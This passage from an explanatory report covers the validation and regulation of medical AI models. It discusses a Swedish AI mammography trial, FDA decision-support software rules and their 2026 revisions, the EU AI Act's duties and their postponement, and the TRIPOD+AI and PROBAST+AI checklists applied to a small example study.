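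Because the trial assigned women to the groups at random, roughly the same number in each should have had cancer. About one woman in 1,000 in the comparison group therefore probably had an undetected cancer. Later screening may find some of these cancers at a more advanced stage. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would only have led to unnecessary treatment. The rise in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, not in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Unnecessary diagnosis is therefore a less likely explanation, but only longer follow-up can settle the question.

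Even a specificity of 98.5% produces many false alarms when fewer than 1% of women have cancer. About 15 healthy women per 1,000 got a false positive in each group, so roughly 70% of positive results with AI were wrong, compared with 75% without it. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which would be a benefit by itself where radiologists are scarce, if safety did not suffer.

### Can validation replace explanation?

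In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that whether a medical tool works reliably should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear how lithium treats bipolar disorder. London argued that if an interpretable model is less accurate, insisting on it may harm patients more than using an opaque one would.

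The Swedish trial supports this argument. Women in the AI group did at least as well as those in the control group, and radiologists did not need to follow the software's calculation for that to happen. A trial measures the benefit directly, so nobody has to infer it from a plausible explanation. The Epic models also show that a readable type of model is not necessarily a sound one. The first version was a logistic regression, and the boosted trees that replaced it are harder to read but did better at all four health systems.

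At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial and could check a suspicious area by eye. Doctors have nothing comparable to look at when a program predicts delirium or sepsis several hours ahead, so good results in mammography are weaker evidence of how well they would use such a program.

Few diseases have 100,000 patients to study either. The trial's comparison of sensitivity rested on nearly 800 known cancers. For a rare disease with 150 new cases a year in a whole country, collecting that many cases would take more than five years even if every patient took part. Researchers need fewer patients if doctors diagnose each one both with and without the model, but this design can't show what happens to patients afterwards. Small cohorts therefore make models hard to validate as well as to train.

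A trial's result also applies only to the version and setting tested. The Swedish results came out three years after the last woman joined, and developers update software more often than that. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software would not save a second reading. Epic's newer sepsis model is even harder to evaluate this way, because each hospital that adjusts it ends up with a slightly different model. A full trial of each one is impractical, so hospitals have to test the model locally and keep monitoring it, which some laws also require.

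In *Beyond Explainability*, a student essay published by Santa Clara University's ethics centre, Hackstadt reports the view that a well-validated opaque model is preferable to a poorly validated readable one, but argues that models should be both well validated and readable. The essay recommends rigorous validation first, then models that are readable by design, with post hoc explanations only for auditing a model as a whole. Hackstadt blames opacity for the failure of Epic's first sepsis model, which is only partly right. The model was a logistic regression, which is not inherently opaque, but Epic kept it proprietary. If outsiders had been able to read its weights, they might have questioned why it used antibiotic orders before hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

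Inspecting a model can reveal faults that a trial might miss, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Tests on past records could not expose this fault. A randomised trial could have, by recording what happened when doctors acted on the model's output, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home. With few of these patients in the trial, any extra deaths among them might have been indistinguishable from chance.

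## Rules and reporting standards: what developers must show

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders had tested it. Whether a developer must prove anything before selling a model depends on the country, the data the model uses and sometimes whether a doctor can check how it reached its result.

### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that helps to diagnose disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria, and a program has to meet all of them:

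1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

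The requirement for independent review is the closest American device law comes to requiring interpretability, but it does not require a readable model. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended patients and the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The description should include the results of validation studies and enough about the data for doctors to judge whether the patients resemble their own. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe, and it allows the software to be proprietary. It also says doctors understand a recommendation better when they can see how the logic applied to their patient. Developers can easily show this for a point score but hardly at all for a neural network. The guidance is not binding,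 however, and developers may satisfy the law in another way.

A developer can still sell a program that fails the review criterion, but only as a device, with the evidence that devices need. The law therefore treats readability partly as a substitute for evidence. Suppose a developer fits a three-item score to routine blood tests from 80 patients. Every doctor can follow the score, so it might qualify for the exemption, and the FDA would never examine its accuracy. The FDA does expect accepted medical sources to support the relevance of each input, which would exclude a blood protein that merely happened to differ between the groups, but not wrong weights for well-known blood tests. Doctors would have to notice the small cohort in the product's description and trust the score less, and the experiments on over-reliance give little reason to expect that most would.

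### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced the new version with another dated 29 January. The FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. The 2022 guidance also counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific answer, so most models in this field counted as devices.

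Software that gives a specific diagnostic output or directive still fails the criteria. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide when only one option is appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote.

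In its examples, the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. It will enforce them if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic variants with no established link to the prediction. Urgent software remains a device because a doctor would not have time to review the basis for its recommendation, and the FDA also cites automation bias. By the same reasoning, an alert for sepsis in the next few hours would probably be a device.

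### Why software that reads scans remains a device

Software that analyses a medical image fails the criterion on images and signals, even if it explains its results clearly. A program may use a radiologist's written finding, such as a suspicious lump in a breast, and still be exempt. If it finds or measures the lump in the image itself, it is a device. For blood sugar, the FDA similarly treats a single laboratory result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

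The memory clinic's model would probably be a device too. The FDA's examples do not mention speech, but equipment that records a voice for a medical purpose seems to fit the agency's description of a system that acquires signals. Cutting the model from 500 measurements to three would not change this. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model for breast ultrasound would not get an easier regulatory route than an opaque network.

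Device developers can follow one of three main routes. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. The evidence required also depends on the task. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, a federal regulation requires test results showing that readers perform better with it. The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups, such as different scanners, to estimate performance in each with a confidence interval.

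These rules require developers to show that a model performs well. They set no minimum number of training patients, because a badly overfitted model should fail an independent test, and they do not require that anyone understand how the model works. Developers can usually meet the rules without a randomised trial, so clearance is weaker evidence of benefit than the Swedish mammography trial.

The FDA has also cut back its general advice on collecting such evidence. On 7 January 2026 it withdrew a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The FDA's text of 29 January still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

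### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, these include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if the device must be assessed by an outside body. Most diagnostic software needs such an assessment under European device law.

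The Act's rules on data come closest to a guard against overfitting. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. The Act sets no minimum number of patients, so a developer with 80 patients from one clinic would have to justify that number, and the outside assessor would have to decide whether the justification was good enough. The Act's definition of validation data says that developers use it partly to prevent overfitting. The term here means the tuning set, a usage that Collins and colleagues warn confuses medical readers.

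Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires that hospitals be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and that the instructions state its accuracy and known limitations. Developers must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable", so the Act does not require an interpretable model or even a post hoc explanation. A separate right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to a different list of high-risk systems, which omits most diagnostic devices.

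Article 14 requires developers to build systems whose overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. A hospital could formally meet this duty with a training course and an override button, but the experiments with clinicians suggest that neither would guarantee that a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis.

### Postponement to August 2028

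None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, moves the start date for AI systems in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on the delay on 7 May. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting on time would have raised costs too much.

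Models already on sale get a longer exemption. If a developer lawfully sells even one unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An overfitted model could therefore stay on the European market for years without meeting the AI Act's rules on data, although device law would still require clinical evidence.

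The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it can limit because device law already gives equal protection. A separate Commission proposal, described in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the main high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Manufacturers have long wanted a single set of rules for their sector, and their trade association, MedTech Europe, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the May deal exempted industrial AI but not devices. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take devices out of the AI Act. Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome, since some of TÜV-Verband's members are paid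 to assess devices.

### Checklists for published studies

Most diagnostic models appear in a journal long before they reach a regulator, if they ever do. Researchers have written standards for publication, and journals decide whether to enforce them.

TRIPOD+AI, the checklist by Collins and colleagues, covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Authors should explain how they chose their sample size and why it was sufficient, how they divided the data, and every step of model-building, including tuning. They should report the model's calibration as well as how well it ranks patients by risk, say whether they tested it on new patients, and give enough detail for others to run it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that measure how accurately an AI test detects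 a disease. It extends an older checklist in which authors should state their intended sample size and how they chose it. STARD-AI deals mainly with measures such as sensitivity and specificity, so TRIPOD+AI is more relevant to calibration.

Both are rules about disclosure. A study with 80 patients, no sample-size calculation and no external validation is weak even if its author reports all of this. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of the study itself. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, in four groups: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Moons and colleagues compare building a model to manufacturing a drug, which happens once, while others can test the result many times. How well a model was built doesn't determine whether its test score is accurate. None of the 34 questions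 is about whether a person can understand how the model works.

### An 80-patient study under PROBAST+AI

Suppose the memory clinic publishes its study. It recruited 40 patients with mild cognitive impairment and, separately, 40 healthy volunteers. It chose the 20 most informative of 500 speech measurements using data from all 80 people, fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and reported an AUROC of 0.90 from five-fold cross-validation. The study has no external cohort. The answers to the most important questions would be as follows.

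| Question, in short | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are the participants representative? | No | The clinic recruited clear cases and volunteers, not everyone who came with memory complaints |
| Building: was the sample size reasonable? | No | A fairly strong model with 500 candidate measurements needs about 20,000 people |
| Building: did the developers address overfitting? | Yes | They used a penalty |
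| Testing: did they avoid scoring only the training data? | Yes | They used cross-validation |
| Testing: was the sample size reasonable? | No | Only 40 people had the condition |
| Testing: did they repeat every step of model-building in each fold? | No | They chose the 20 measurements once, using all 80 people |
| Testing: did they use suitable measures of performance? | No | They did not report calibration |

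The separate question about leakage between a training set and a test set does not apply here, because the clinic used cross-validation rather than a single split. An assessor would instead find the leak through the question about repeating every step in each fold. The assessor would probably record high concern about how the clinic built the model and a high risk of bias in its score. If the assessor wanted to use the model in general practice, where far fewer people have the condition, they would also have high concern about whether it applies.

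If the clinic reran the analysis with nested cross-validation and added a calibration curve, the last two answers would become "yes". The AUROC might fall to 0.65, but that estimate would be less inflated by overfitting. The sample would still be too small and the recruitment unrepresentative, so the overall ratings would probably stay the same.

Moons and colleagues allow an assessor to lower the risk-of-bias rating of a model that has had only internal validation if the developers used a large dataset and the other groups of questions raised no concerns. A dataset of eighty people would be too small to qualify. A single "no" does not force a poor rating, so two careful assessors could disagree about a borderline study. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision, the wide interval that comes with few test patients, but a small test sample still counts against a study in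 the tool's questions about bias. The answers in the table would be the same if the model were an opaque network or a three-item score instead of a regression.

### How far authors comply

Moons and colleagues summarise a series of reviews that found most studies of AI prediction models were poorly conducted and reported, with a high risk of bias. The causes included small samples, badly handled missing data and failure to address overfitting, which agrees with the audits of published models. Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 and found that the median study reported about 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist.

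Those studies came out before TRIPOD+AI, so they cannot show whether the new checklist helps. A tool for scoring compliance with it appeared only in December 2025 (*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, 2025). The standards rest on expert agreement. For PROBAST+AI, between 95 and 144 people answered each of three survey rounds, and the team generally kept questions that at least 80% of them supported. That is a reasonable way to write a checklist, but it is not evidence that models that follow it diagnose patients better.

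Reporting can still help when researchers make a mistake. In the study of early diabetic kidney disease, they miscalculated the minimum sample size but published the numbers they had put into the formula, so anyone could redo the calculation and find the error.
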